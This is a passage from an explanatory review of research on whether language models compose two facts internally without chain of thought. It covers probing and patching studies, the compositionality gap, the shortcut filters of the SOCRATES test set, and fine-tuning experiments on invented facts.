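| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% / 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% / 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 | 56–66% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% / 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 | 62–63% |

The bridge entity was readable in 41–78% of the prompts that the models got wrong, so a model can have the bridge entity available and still not use it successfully. Patchscopes did not find the bridge entity at that token in 25–54% of the prompts that the models got right. Some of those answers may have come from shortcuts that the filter missed, or the model may have held the bridge entity at another token or in a form that Patchscopes could not read. The probes of Johnston and colleagues had also failed to distinguish composing models from memorising ones.

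Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the last token of "Imagine" to the last token of the prompt, in seven layers at a time. If this changed a correct answer, the blocked information mattered. This test and two ways of reading the bridge entity at the end of the prompt together gave some sign of information passing between the two tokens in 78–97% of correct answers. But the last token of "Imagine" also carries the head entity. A direct link from the song to Yoko Ono could send information along the same path, so blocking that path doesn't distinguish composition from a head-answer shortcut.

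### Giving the second hop more layers

Biran and colleagues suspected that many failures happen because the model finds the bridge entity too late for the remaining layers to look up the second fact. Their layer measurements give this idea only modest support. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared at later layers when the answer was wrong than when it was right, though in one of them the difference was just 0.2 layers. In the other two models, it appeared earlier when the answer was wrong.

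Back-patching is a more direct test. The researchers recorded a hidden state from a higher layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the state into a lower layer at the same token. The state then passed through the layers in between a second time. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token.

These figures are the most that back-patching could achieve, because Biran and colleagues counted a prompt as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so a few successes may be due to chance. The researchers don't propose back-patching as a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use, and they expect chain of thought to work much better.

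Giving the second hop more time may not explain all the successes. In 33–65% of the wrong answers, the correct answer was already readable from the model's state at the end of the prompt. Feeding that state back in may have strengthened an answer that the model had retrieved too weakly to write, whether it had used the intermediate entity or a shortcut.

### When the answer appears first

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Layer-Order Inversion* that the answer sometimes becomes readable before the bridge entity. They used Patchscopes on MQuAKE questions that LLaMA 3 8B and GPT-J had answered correctly. On four-hop questions, LLaMA 3 8B's answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, at the end of the question, while the first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.6, at the head entity. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity appeared before the answer on average, even with four hops.

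On two-hop questions, Liu and colleagues found that LLaMA 3 8B's bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 on average and its answer at layer 10.1. They write that they saw no inversion on two-hop questions, which is true of the averages. But among the individual questions where Patchscopes found both entities in that model, the answer came before the first bridge entity in 37.2% of two-hop questions, 46.0% of three-hop questions and 69.8% of four-hop questions.

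A model may not always work through a question one hop at a time. Instead, the wording of the whole question may activate likely answers early, and upper layers then select among them. An answer that depended on this early signal alone would be a shortcut.

Some of the early answers may be accidental. Liu and colleagues warn that Patchscopes is noisy in lower layers and may output a common country or city that happens to be correct. Since they record the earliest layer at which a name appears, one accidental match can shift the result. The four-hop inversion in LLaMA 3 8B remained after they discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question, although the gap shrank to 0.2 layers in one version of this check.

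Their causal test is more informative. They ran each question with noise added to the head entity, then copied individual hidden states from that run into a normal one. If the probability of the correct answer dropped sharply, the replaced state had mattered. In GPT-J, lower-layer states near the end of the question mattered more than those at the head entity, especially on longer questions. In LLaMA 3 8B, these late-question states mattered much less. So LLaMA, where the answer appeared before the bridge on average, seems to have depended little on the states where the answer appeared.

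### Tasks that leave no trace of the bridge

Khandelwal and Pavlick studied 18 two-step tasks, including factual, arithmetic and translation tasks. Each prompt gave ten examples of inputs with their answers, followed by a new input. In one task, the prompt paired film titles with years, and the model had to infer that each year was the director's birth year. They left out the names of the relations because a phrase such as "the director's birth year" might have encouraged the model to compose the two steps.

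LLaMA 3 3B failed on 20–100% of the examples for which it could do each step separately, depending on the task. On four representative tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for the 1B model to 39% for the 405B model, with no improvement between 70B and 405B. Larger models were better at combining steps, although Yang and colleagues' second-hop test had shown no such trend.

To see how the smaller model reached its correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to find the intermediate result's best rank at any layer. They scored it as 1 divided by the rank, so first place scored 1 and tenth place 0.1. In 82% of examples the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate result was usually either obvious or almost invisible. Nearly all the Spanish-opposite examples were in the first group and nearly all the film-director examples in the second. Traces could also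 differ within the same kind of calculation, as they did between adding 10 and doubling and adding 100 and doubling.

The simple rule the researchers fitted from inputs to answers was a shift, answer ≈ input + b, where b is the same list of numbers for every film. Across five models, how well this shift fitted accounted for 61–75% of the variation between tasks in how visible the intermediate result was. The fit of a more flexible linear map, which multiplies the input by a matrix, accounted for 53% on average.

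The relationship depends partly on the measurements. When the researchers replaced the logit lens with a version of Patchscopes, the fit accounted for only 30% of the variation in LLaMA 3 3B. The quality of the fit may also partly reflect how similar a task's answers are. A model represents all years similarly, so a shift that turns every film into a typical year could score well without distinguishing between directors' ages. Both measurements also use only the first token of the answer. If that token gives only the decade, the model could still identify the director when it writes the final digit. Visibility may also depend on the type of bridge entity, a possibility that *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) examines for countries and years.

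Khandelwal and Pavlick used activation patching to check whether a visible intermediate result affected the answer. Suppose the model has to translate the opposite of "hot" into German in one run, and the opposite of "big" into Spanish in another. They would copy the state where "cold" was most visible from the German run into the Spanish run. On average, patches like this raised the probability of the answer corresponding to "frío" (Spanish for "cold"), which was not the correct answer in either run. The model must have translated the copied opposite into the new language. The German answer also became more likely, so the state contained more than the opposite. The effects were weaker for questions about companies and their headquarters or chief executives, but they were still larger when the intermediate result had been visible.

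The visibility of the intermediate result explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. A model can answer correctly without the intermediate result when a direct rule fits, and it can find the intermediate result but fail at the second step. When the researchers combined all the tasks, correct answers showed clearer traces of the intermediate result than wrong ones, probably because some tasks contributed more correct answers than others. Within individual tasks, the intermediate result was often clearly visible even when the answer was wrong.

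### Direct and two-step paths to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used an attribution graph to trace both kinds of route in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The graph also has direct positive connections from Dallas to Austin, which form a head-answer shortcut.

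Lindsey and colleagues then tested the two-step path in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. They also made a graph for a similar prompt about Oakland, then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt instead. The model answered "Sacramento".

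This is strong evidence that the model uses the state to choose the capital. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but any direct link to Austin was too weak to preserve the original answer. The experiment doesn't show how much each path contributed before the intervention, because the researchers pushed the Texas features below zero instead of just switching them off. To compare the paths, they could weaken only the direct connections, then only those that pass through Texas, and see which change makes "Austin" less likely.

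It's also hard to know how typical the Dallas prompt is. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from those. They found several parallel paths in almost every prompt they investigated, though. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can show that information about Texas reached the end of the prompt but not why the model moved it there.

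## How can a test on real facts exclude shortcuts?

Tracing a model's computation requires access to its internals, which the developers of most commercial models don't give to outsiders. A test designer can instead leave out questions a shortcut seems likely to answer. If the filtering works, a right answer given without written steps is good evidence that the model combined the facts. With real facts, though, the designer has to work out what the model may have read in training.

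### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues used Compositional Celebrities, a set of two-hop questions about famous people, to measure how well models combine facts. In one type of question, the answer is the calling code of the country where a celebrity was born. For Frida Kahlo, the bridge entity is Mexico and the code is 52.

Let K be the questions for which a model answers both one-hop questions correctly, and C the questions in K for which it also answers the two-hop question correctly. Then

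compositionality gap = 1 − |C| / |K|

If a model knows both facts for 600 questions and answers 360 of the two-hop versions correctly, its gap is 40%. The denominator includes only those 600 questions, so a model isn't penalised for facts it never learned. Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family and found that the gap persisted even in the largest model, with 175 billion parameters.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap persists in newer models. On four tasks with 100 examples each, it fell from 74% to 49% as the OLMo 2 models grew from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's gap was also 49%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, had smaller gaps. The gap was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. Across all 18 tasks, the share of examples for which Llama 3 3B could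 do every step separately did not predict the share for which it could combine them (r² = 0.00).

The gap measures failure well but composition poorly, because C includes every right answer, however the model got it. A model that used shortcuts to get 60% of the answers and never composed facts would have a gap of 40%, the same as a model that properly composed 60% of the answers.

### Celebrities and their countries

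Famous people are a risky choice for such a test because so much has been written about them. Kahlo lived in Mexico City, for example, so a model could link her name to the capital of her birth country without using the country.

A later audit searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for documents that contained both the head entity and the answer. It found at least one for 85.3% of the 8,693 questions in Compositional Celebrities. That leaves 1,278 questions with no such document. (The published total is 1,728, but this is a misprint, since the rows of the table sum to 1,278.)

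These matches show only that a model could have learned a head-answer shortcut. Some may be accidental, since a short answer such as a two-digit calling code can appear in a long document for unrelated reasons.

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, found signs that models do use the country when they answer these questions. They took 6,547 of the questions, about three-quarters of the set, which all concern a celebrity's country of birth. There were 14 types of question and 117 possible countries. They then tested four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters:

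1. At each layer, use the logit lens to read a score for each of the 117 countries.
2. At the top layer, read a score for each possible answer, such as each calling code.
3. For each type of question, fit a linear formula that predicts the answer scores from the country scores: score(answer) = Σ Q(answer, country) × score(country).

The table of weights, Q, is the same for every celebrity. From about two-thirds of the way up the network, the country scores accounted on average for more than half of the variation in the answer scores. For calling codes in LLaMA 2 13B, they accounted for 86%. On average, the middle-layer country scores also predicted the final answer scores better than the middle-layer answer scores did.

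Shalev and colleagues conclude that a model processes several countries at once. If Mexico scores highest for Kahlo and Spain comes next, then Mexico's calling code, 52, should score higher than Spain's, 34. They found this matching order on average among the ten highest-scoring countries. A direct link from Kahlo to 52 would not explain why the other codes follow the order of their countries. But they did not test whether changing the country scores would change the answer. A Spanish-sounding name could raise the scores of Spanish-speaking countries and, separately, those of their calling codes.

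They also asked 1,400 questions about people who don't exist, using 100 invented names. They report that the same process happens even when the model has nothing to recall.

A model that has never learned where someone was born can guess the country from the person's name and then look up its calling code. Checking that the model knows both one-hop facts may not reveal the guess, because the model can also use the name to answer the question about the birthplace. Test designers therefore also have to remove people whose names make their country easy to guess.

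### Building SOCRATES

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* is the most thorough attempt to filter real facts in this way. Its test set, SOCRATES (for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"), contains 7,232 questions selected from about 100,000 candidates.

Suppose one candidate asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the Czech poet Jaroslav Seifert. It would go through the filters as follows:

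1. **Choice of relations.** The researchers selected relations whose answers are hard to guess from the wording alone. The literature prize goes to a different writer almost every year, so no single name is a good default, and the candidate passes. The Olympic question is weaker here because the United States has hosted so often.
2. **Guessable names.** They removed questions in which the head entity's name suggests the answer, as "University of Washington" suggests the United States. Nothing in Johansson's name points to Seifert, so the candidate passes again.
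3. **Other relations.** They removed pairs of head and answer entities that are also connected by a different relation. The Olympic question fails because Johansson is a citizen of the United States. She has no obvious connection to Seifert.
4. **Co-occurrence.** They searched 4.8 billion documents for the head and answer entities and removed pairs that appeared together. The candidate probably fails here, because a page listing the births and prizes of 1984 could easily name both Johansson and Seifert.
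5. **Web search.** They also checked for pages that mention both entities, since the document collections don't cover the whole web. The same kind of page would count against the candidate here.

A similar question about a less famous person born in 1984 would have a better chance of excluding shortcuts, because pages about the year are less likely to mention that person.

The co-occurrence filter is strict enough to remove a pair even if the two names are thousands of words apart, where a model would probably learn little from seeing them together. A document that states both one-hop facts using the entities' names must contain the head entity, the bridge entity and the answer. Searching for the head entity and the answer therefore finds documents from which a model could have memorised the whole chain, as well as those that state the answer directly.

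### Scoring the answers

Even after these filters, a particular model may be able to guess some answers. The researchers therefore applied three further rules when scoring each model:

- They counted a question only if the model answered both one-hop questions correctly.
- They also asked the question without the head entity, as Biran and colleagues had done to clean their prompts. For the Nobel question, the shortened prompt might ask who won the prize "in the year of birth". If the model still names Seifert, its answer doesn't depend on Johansson, so the question can't show that the model composed the facts.
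- They discarded responses in which the model wrote out its reasoning. If it writes "1984" before naming Seifert, it has done the first hop in text.

Latent composability is the percentage of the remaining questions that the model answers correctly. It is close to 100% minus the compositionality gap, but it excludes guesses and written reasoning.

Suppose a model knows both facts for 600 questions. It can answer 60 of them without the head entity, and on another 40 it writes out the bridge entity before giving the right answer. The test discards these 100 cases. The model answers 45 of the remaining 500 correctly, so its latent composability is 45/500, or 9%. Counting the discarded cases as successes would have raised its score to 145/600, or 24%.

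Question filters and scoring rules deal with different shortcuts. Removing the head entity from the prompt reveals relation-answer shortcuts, since only the relation is left to guess from, but it can't reveal head-answer shortcuts, which start from the removed name. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) object in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that filtering prompts at test time, as Biran and colleagues did, leaves open whether a model memorised the facts together during training. SOCRATES partly answers this objection because its creators also searched training text.

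### Countries and years

In the late-2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's latent composability was 8.4% and GPT-4o's was 7.6%. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o reached 92.8%. It evidently knew the facts and understood the questions, so most of its difficulty came from combining the facts without writing anything down.

Without the safeguards, scores were about three times as high. Shortcuts may not explain the whole difference, though, because the excluded questions also tend to involve better-known entities.

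The best models scored 80% or more when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% or 6% when it was a year. Large language models of that period could therefore compose some real facts in a single pass, even on questions chosen to exclude shortcuts, but they couldn't do it reliably across subjects. Newer models score higher on a different set of real facts, according to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*.

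GPT-4o's results also show how much a score depends on the questions. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, it combined the steps on 51% of the examples where it could do each step separately (a 49% gap), compared with 7.6% on SOCRATES. Their four tasks included translation and arithmetic as well as factual recall, and none used a year as the bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick also did not screen the examples for co-occurrence.

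The reason countries are so much easier than years is uncertain. Ordinary text may give models more practice with countries, since writers rarely go from someone's birth year to other events of that year. This is consistent with experiments by Karmim and colleagues, in which small models learned to compose facts about invented people only if those people had appeared in two-hop contexts during pretraining. Another possibility is that models represent neighbouring years so similarly that a state representing 1984 could easily retrieve the laureate for 1983 or 1985.

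Some of the success with countries could also come from clues that the filters missed. In many questions, there are fewer countries to choose from than people or years, and a name can suggest a region without containing a place name.

The researchers examined the models' hidden states and found representations of the bridge entity more often in the types of question that models composed well. This supports the view that models identified the bridge country when they answered those questions correctly, and that failures with years often began before the second hop, although only an intervention could confirm it.

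They also examined the training history of OLMo, a language model whose developers publish its training data and saved versions from different stages of pretraining, so they could check when the model learned each fact and when it started to answer the two-hop question. A model that composes should learn both one-hop facts before it can answer reliably, whereas one with a direct link might give the right answer earlier. The researchers report that latent multi-hop reasoning emerged during pretraining. But the check covers only 12 cases, so it is better evidence that composition can develop this way than that it usually does.

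### An overall score that mostly measures years

The filters removed questions unevenly. Of the 7,232 questions left in SOCRATES, 6,975 (more than 96%) have a year as the bridge entity. In Compositional Celebrities, by contrast, at least three-quarters of the questions have a country as the bridge entity.

A rough calculation shows how much this affects the overall score. Assume that a model knows all the facts, composes 6% of the questions about years, and composes 80% of all the others:

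| Bridge entity | Questions | Share composed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | 6% | 419 |
| Anything else | 257 | 80% | 206 |
| Total | 7,232 | 8.6% | 625 |

The total is close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score of 8.4%, although almost a third of the right answers come from less than 4% of the questions. If the model answered all 257 of those questions correctly, its overall score would rise only to 9.3%. If it instead doubled its success rate on year questions to 12%, the score would rise to 14.4%.

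Giving years and the other bridge entities equal weight would produce an average of 43%. Nobody knows how often each kind comes up in the reasoning people care about, so this average isn't the true score either. Reporting the two results separately, as the researchers also did, is more informative.

The result for countries is less precise because it depends on few questions. Even if all 257 questions had countries as bridge entities and a model knew every fact, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With 100 usable questions, the margin would be about 8 points. These margins cover only chance variation between questions, and the uncertainty is greater if many questions share the same relations.

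### Filtering for obscurity

A question stays in SOCRATES only if none of the billions of documents checked contains both its head entity and its answer. This favours obscure entities and unusual pairings. But a question counts only if the model also knows both one-hop facts, so the usable questions come from a narrow range of facts that are neither too famous nor too obscure.

The scoring rules count a fact as known even if the model recalls it too late, or too weakly, to use it in a second hop. The low score for years may therefore partly reflect weak recall of the birth years of minor figures. A test on more famous people might give a higher score even if the model used no shortcuts. Because famous people were removed, it is hard to tell how much of the low score comes from weak recall and how much from the lack of shortcuts.

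Obscurity can also distort comparisons between models, because each model is scored only on the questions for which it recalls both facts. Suppose model A recalls the facts for 1,000 easy questions and composes them correctly for 100 questions, or 10%. Model B recalls the facts for the same 1,000 questions and for 2,000 harder ones. It composes them correctly for 150 of the easy questions (15%) and 60 of the harder ones (3%), so its overall score is 210/3,000, or 7%. Model B does better on the questions the two models share, but its overall score is lower because it is also scored on the harder ones. Comparing the models only on questions for which both recall the facts would remove this effect.

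### What a search of public text can miss

The co-occurrence filter relies on a substitute for the real training data. Developers of closed models don't publish what they trained on, so researchers can only search public collections and hope that these are similar enough. Karmim and colleagues argue that outsiders therefore can't diagnose why proprietary models fail to compose facts. The same difficulty applies to explaining why these models succeed.

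A public collection can still be useful if it covers only part of a model's training data. Suppose a pair of entities appears together in m of the model's training documents, and the public collection contains each of those documents with probability f. If the documents are independent, the chance that a search finds none of them is (1 − f)ᵐ:

| Coverage, f | 1 document | 10 documents | 50 documents |
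|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |

So the search should find most pairs that appear together often, which are most likely to produce a strong direct link. It will miss many pairs that appear together only once or twice, but a model is less likely to learn a shortcut from those.

The calculation is too optimistic when the public collections lack whole categories of text. If a developer has licensed books or private databases that no public collection includes, f is zero for those documents, however many of them mention the pair. A search for names can also miss nicknames, other spellings and translations. The web search can find pages outside the collections, but not private text.

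Even a complete search might not exclude every head-answer shortcut. Lin and colleagues showed in a simplified model that direct links can form between entities that never appeared together.

SOCRATES also becomes less reliable with time. Its questions and answers are online, so each head entity now appears with its answer in at least one public file. A model trained after the release may have had that file in its training data.

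## Do invented facts give a cleaner test?

If an experimenter makes up a fact, no earlier text can have linked its head entity to its answer. The experimenter can fine-tune a model on invented one-hop facts and then ask two-hop questions about them, without guessing what its pretraining data contained.

Invented facts can still allow shortcuts if they follow too regular a pattern. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) reports that BERT could not learn to combine invented facts until the researchers arranged the entities in groups of ten whose members shared the same relations. But the training data then included 90% of the two-hop answers, so BERT could have inferred the rest from other members of each group without using the bridge entity.

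### Russ, Hay and Showing

Balesni and colleagues avoided such patterns. They invented 693 triplets, each with a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one of them, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They split the triplets into two sets:

- For 450 "demonstrated" triplets, the training data contained both one-hop facts and the two-hop question, answered once with a chain of thought and once without. These examples were meant to teach the model to combine facts.
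- For 243 "undemonstrated" triplets, the training data contained only the one-hop facts. The two-hop questions about these triplets were the test.

They wrote every question and answer in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 training examples, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

The models learned the one-hop facts and could usually combine them in a chain of thought. When they had to name the city immediately, all four did no better than chance.

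A model can learn something about the right answer without ranking it first, so Balesni and colleagues also checked the loss for Llama and Qwen. The loss was almost the same for the correct cities as for the same cities shuffled among the questions. So the models gave the correct city about as much probability as the birthplace of somebody else's spouse.

### Two attempts to help from the inside

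Fine-tuning might have stored the birthplaces in earlier layers than the marriages, which is the wrong order for answering the two-hop questions. To prevent this, Balesni and colleagues first taught Llama the marriages by changing only layers 0 to 12, then the birthplaces by changing only layers 12 to 24, and finally trained the whole network on the two-hop questions. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance, so the order in which the facts are stored can't be the only problem.

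They also tried to make the model retrieve the bridge entity, by adding a second term to the training loss:

L = L_LM + c × L_aux

L_LM is the ordinary next-word loss, and c sets the weight of the new term, L_aux. L_aux is high when the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "Russ's spouse" does not represent Hay. The researchers measured this with the logit lens in one version and compared the hidden state with the embedding of "Hay" in another. Neither version improved the answers.

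L_aux reached zero on the training questions but stayed high on the test questions. The model had apparently memorised which hidden state to produce for each training question instead of learning to look up a spouse. So the experiment doesn't show whether a model that did retrieve Hay would have gone on to find Showing. Balesni and colleagues also note that L_aux rewards the model only for representing the bridge entity, not for using it.

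### Facts that share a document

Llama did answer some of the two-hop questions without a chain of thought when both facts about a triplet always appeared in the same training document. But this brings back the co-occurrence that invented facts were supposed to remove. Balesni and colleagues suggest that seeing both facts together makes the head entity directly predictive of the answer, so the success may come from a new shortcut between the head entity and the answer.

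They also put other text between the two facts. Details about the couple's height and hobbies made little difference. Facts about three other triplets lowered accuracy, and facts about ten others reduced it to chance, although the loss was still lower on the correct answers than on random ones. Balesni and colleagues take the lower loss as a sign of some two-hop reasoning. But a model that had only linked Russ to the 11 cities in the document would also have a lower loss on the correct answer than on random answers from the whole test set.

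A more informative test would be to check whether the model prefers Showing to the other cities in Russ's documents. Another useful test would be to ask where Russ was born. The training text doesn't include his birthplace, so a model that still answers "Showing" has probably learned a direct link between Russ and Showing.

Llama could also answer some questions without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts, mixed in random order with the facts of ten other triplets. It couldn't have learned a link between Russ and Showing here. But guessing one of the 11 cities in the prompt would be right 9% of the time, so accuracy above zero isn't enough to show composition.

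### One invented fact and one real one

The study's best evidence for composition comes from combining an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, which the model could answer only if it already knew that Martin Odersky created Scala. They made 17 datasets of this kind, with about 20 invented facts in each, and asked 63 types of two-hop question.

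Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It correctly answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without a chain of thought. If it recalled the real fact behind every question it got right, it combined the two facts in about 31% of the cases where it recalled the real one. Results varied widely between question types.

Balesni and colleagues argue that no shortcut could have produced this result. That is probably true of Scala, since nothing in Nadia's name suggests a programming language. But another dataset gives her country of birth as Finland, where Virtanen is a very common surname, so a model might answer some questions about that country without using the invented fact. Asking the same questions before fine-tuning would show how often a model can answer from the names alone.

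Their design builds on work by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, which did include such a check. Feng and colleagues also put the invented fact in either position:

- In the first hop, they taught the model that John Doe lives in Tokyo and asked what language people speak in his city.
- In the second hop, they taught it that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji Temple.

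They ranked the 20 possible answers by the probability the model gave them, counting from 0, so random ordering would give the right answer an average rank of 9.5. The model was OLMo-7b. They also repeated the fine-tuning with some of its 32 layers frozen, so that it could store the new fact only in the others:

| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | Average rank, invented fact first | Average rank, invented fact second |
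|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

Before fine-tuning, the model ranked answers about as well as random ordering would, so it could not infer the right answer from the names. After full fine-tuning, it always ranked the right answer first when the invented fact was in the first hop, and usually ranked it near the top when the invented fact was in the second.

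The model recalled the invented facts themselves perfectly in the first three rows. But a fact stored only in the last 8 layers was of little use for the first hop, and a fact stored only in the first 24 layers was of little use for the second. We would expect this if the model looks up one fact and then the other. If "John Doe" had simply become associated with everything Japanese, where the model stored the fact should have mattered less.

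Feng and colleagues used only famous cities and had the model rank 20 answers, which is easier than producing one. This may explain why their results look so much better than the 20% that Balesni and colleagues found.

### Two invented facts that did combine

Feng and colleagues also invented both links. They assigned an animal to each of 20 real cities and made up two verbs, "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". The training data never stated a city's animal by itself, so the model had to infer it from 80 people for whom the data included both sentences.

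They then taught the model only the "dax" sentence for 20 new people. It could generally work out the right animals if its earlier training had presented the "dax" sentences before the "wug" sentences, or the two kinds mixed together. It did much worse if the "wug" sentences had come first. Feng and colleagues' explanation is that a model that already knows John Doe goes with Tokyo can learn the tiger sentence by linking the city to the animal, while a model that doesn't know this yet can only memorise the animal.

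To check that such a route existed, they moved it into another model:

1. Train a model on the "dax" sentences and then on the "wug" sentences, and record how the weights change in the second stage.
2. Train a second copy of the original model on "dax" sentences that give the same people different cities.
3. Add the recorded change to the weights of the second copy.

The second copy should output each person's old animal if the change contained only memorised answers, and the animal of the person's new city if it contained a mapping from cities to animals. The average rank of the new animals improved from 9.13 to 1.13, which is strong evidence that the answers depended on the city. The average rank of the old animals also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the first model had memorised some answers too.

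This experiment gave the model much more help than the one by Balesni and colleagues with Russ and Hay. The new people were unfamiliar, but the model had already made the step from Tokyo to the tiger for several others. In the Russ and Hay experiment, the model had never used Hay as a bridge entity.

### Why separately learned facts may not combine

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents Hay differently when it is about to write the name than when it reads it. They also considered whether the model stores fine-tuned facts differently from pretrained ones, but they point out that this wouldn't explain why a model can combine a fine-tuned fact with a pretrained one.

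Another possible cause is that the training data never used Hay's birthplace as a second hop. Johnston and colleagues found that models need such examples for each hop, apparently because they store each fact twice. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues and in *How Do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, models needed them only for the second hop.

In the table comparing the experiments, "practised" means the model had already used the fact in that position in some two-hop example. For real facts, this is a guess about what happened during pretraining.

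| Experiment | First fact practised | Second fact practised | Did the model combine them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues, both invented | No | No | No |
| Johnston and colleagues, first fact held out | No | Yes | No |
| Johnston and colleagues, second fact held out | Yes | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, first fact held out | No | Yes | Yes, after long training |
| Zhang and colleagues, second fact held out | Yes | No | No |
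| Feng and colleagues, both invented | No | Yes | Yes |
| Balesni and colleagues, first fact invented | No | Probably | About 20% of the time |
| Feng and colleagues, first fact invented | No | Probably | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues, second fact invented | Probably | No | Usually |

Practice explains why the models could not get from Russ to Showing. But the last three rows don't fit the rule that a model must practise every fact in its position, because the invented fact in those rows had appeared only on its own. The last row also conflicts with the weaker rule that only the second fact needs practice.

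In all the cases where pretrained models succeeded, the bridge entity was one they had learned well, such as Tokyo or Scala. Hay, by contrast, appeared in only two of the facts the model was trained on, and the model may not have formed a representation of Hay that it could use for anything else. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Johnston and colleagues' small models failed on unpractised second facts even when they had practised other facts about the same bridge entity.

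A model may also be able to use some facts more easily than others, even when it recalls them equally well. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which a model can use to make further inferences, from "inert" ones, which it can only repeat. A fact was more likely to be active if a simple linear method could read it from the model before fine-tuning, and this linear readability predicted generalisation better than recall did. The study tested rough statistical inferences, not two-hop questions, so it supports this idea only indirectly.

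The training data may also have discouraged composition. Each of the 450 demonstrated questions went through a different bridge person, which made memorising answers easiest relative to composing. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this may have put too little pressure on the models to compose. Removing the two-hop examples altogether did not change the result.

### Spurious successes and spurious failures

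Balesni and colleagues warn, based on their results, that testing only real facts or only invented ones can mislead researchers. A model tested only on real facts may appear to compose them when it has memorised the answer or read both facts in one document. If researchers test only invented facts, they may conclude that models can't compose at all, when the model failed because the experiment is so unlike ordinary training.

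Karmim and colleagues saw the same failure when invented facts were part of pretraining, so it may not be due to the way fine-tuning teaches new facts, which is quickly and from very uniform text. Their standard models correctly answered 97% of one-hop questions about people who appeared in no two-hop examples. But even when a model could name someone's friend and that friend's birthday, it almost never gave the friend's birthday in one step.

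The details of fine-tuning can still change the result. Feng and colleagues found that OLMo-7b learned the invented facts equally well at two learning rates (the size of each training step), but was much worse at combining them at the higher rate. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama at a learning rate about 13 times as high when both facts were invented as when one was real. They report that, in preliminary experiments, neither the learning rate nor the number of wordings or passes through the data explained the difference in results.

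Results also vary by model. In Feng and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B could combine an invented fact with a real one to some extent, but less reliably than OLMo-7b, especially when the invented fact came second. The largest model in any of these experiments was GPT-4o, from 2024, and Balesni and colleagues tested it only with two invented facts learned separately.

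## How well do recent models compose facts when shortcuts are hard to use?

Text about real facts may already link the head entity to the answer, and invented facts may be too unlike what a model learned in pretraining. Greenblatt avoided both problems by using real, familiar facts in combinations that people rarely write about. One of his questions is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Both facts probably appear many times in a model's training data, but few writers have reason to mention Tesla and radon together.

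### Joining facts through numbers

Greenblatt built his questions from templates:

1. Start with something that has a whole number as its answer, such as an element's atomic number, the age at which a person died, or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives.
2. Use the number to pick out something else. It could be the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in the year 1900 plus that number.
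3. For a longer chain, ask for a further fact about the state or the winner, such as the state's motto or the day of the month on which the winner was born.

He chose templates with many possible answers and many possible bridge entities, so that always guessing the most likely one would succeed less than 5% of the time. This makes relation-answer shortcuts nearly useless. He joined facts from unrelated subjects to make head-answer shortcuts unlikely. He also avoided phrases that practically name the bridge entity, such as "17th US president".

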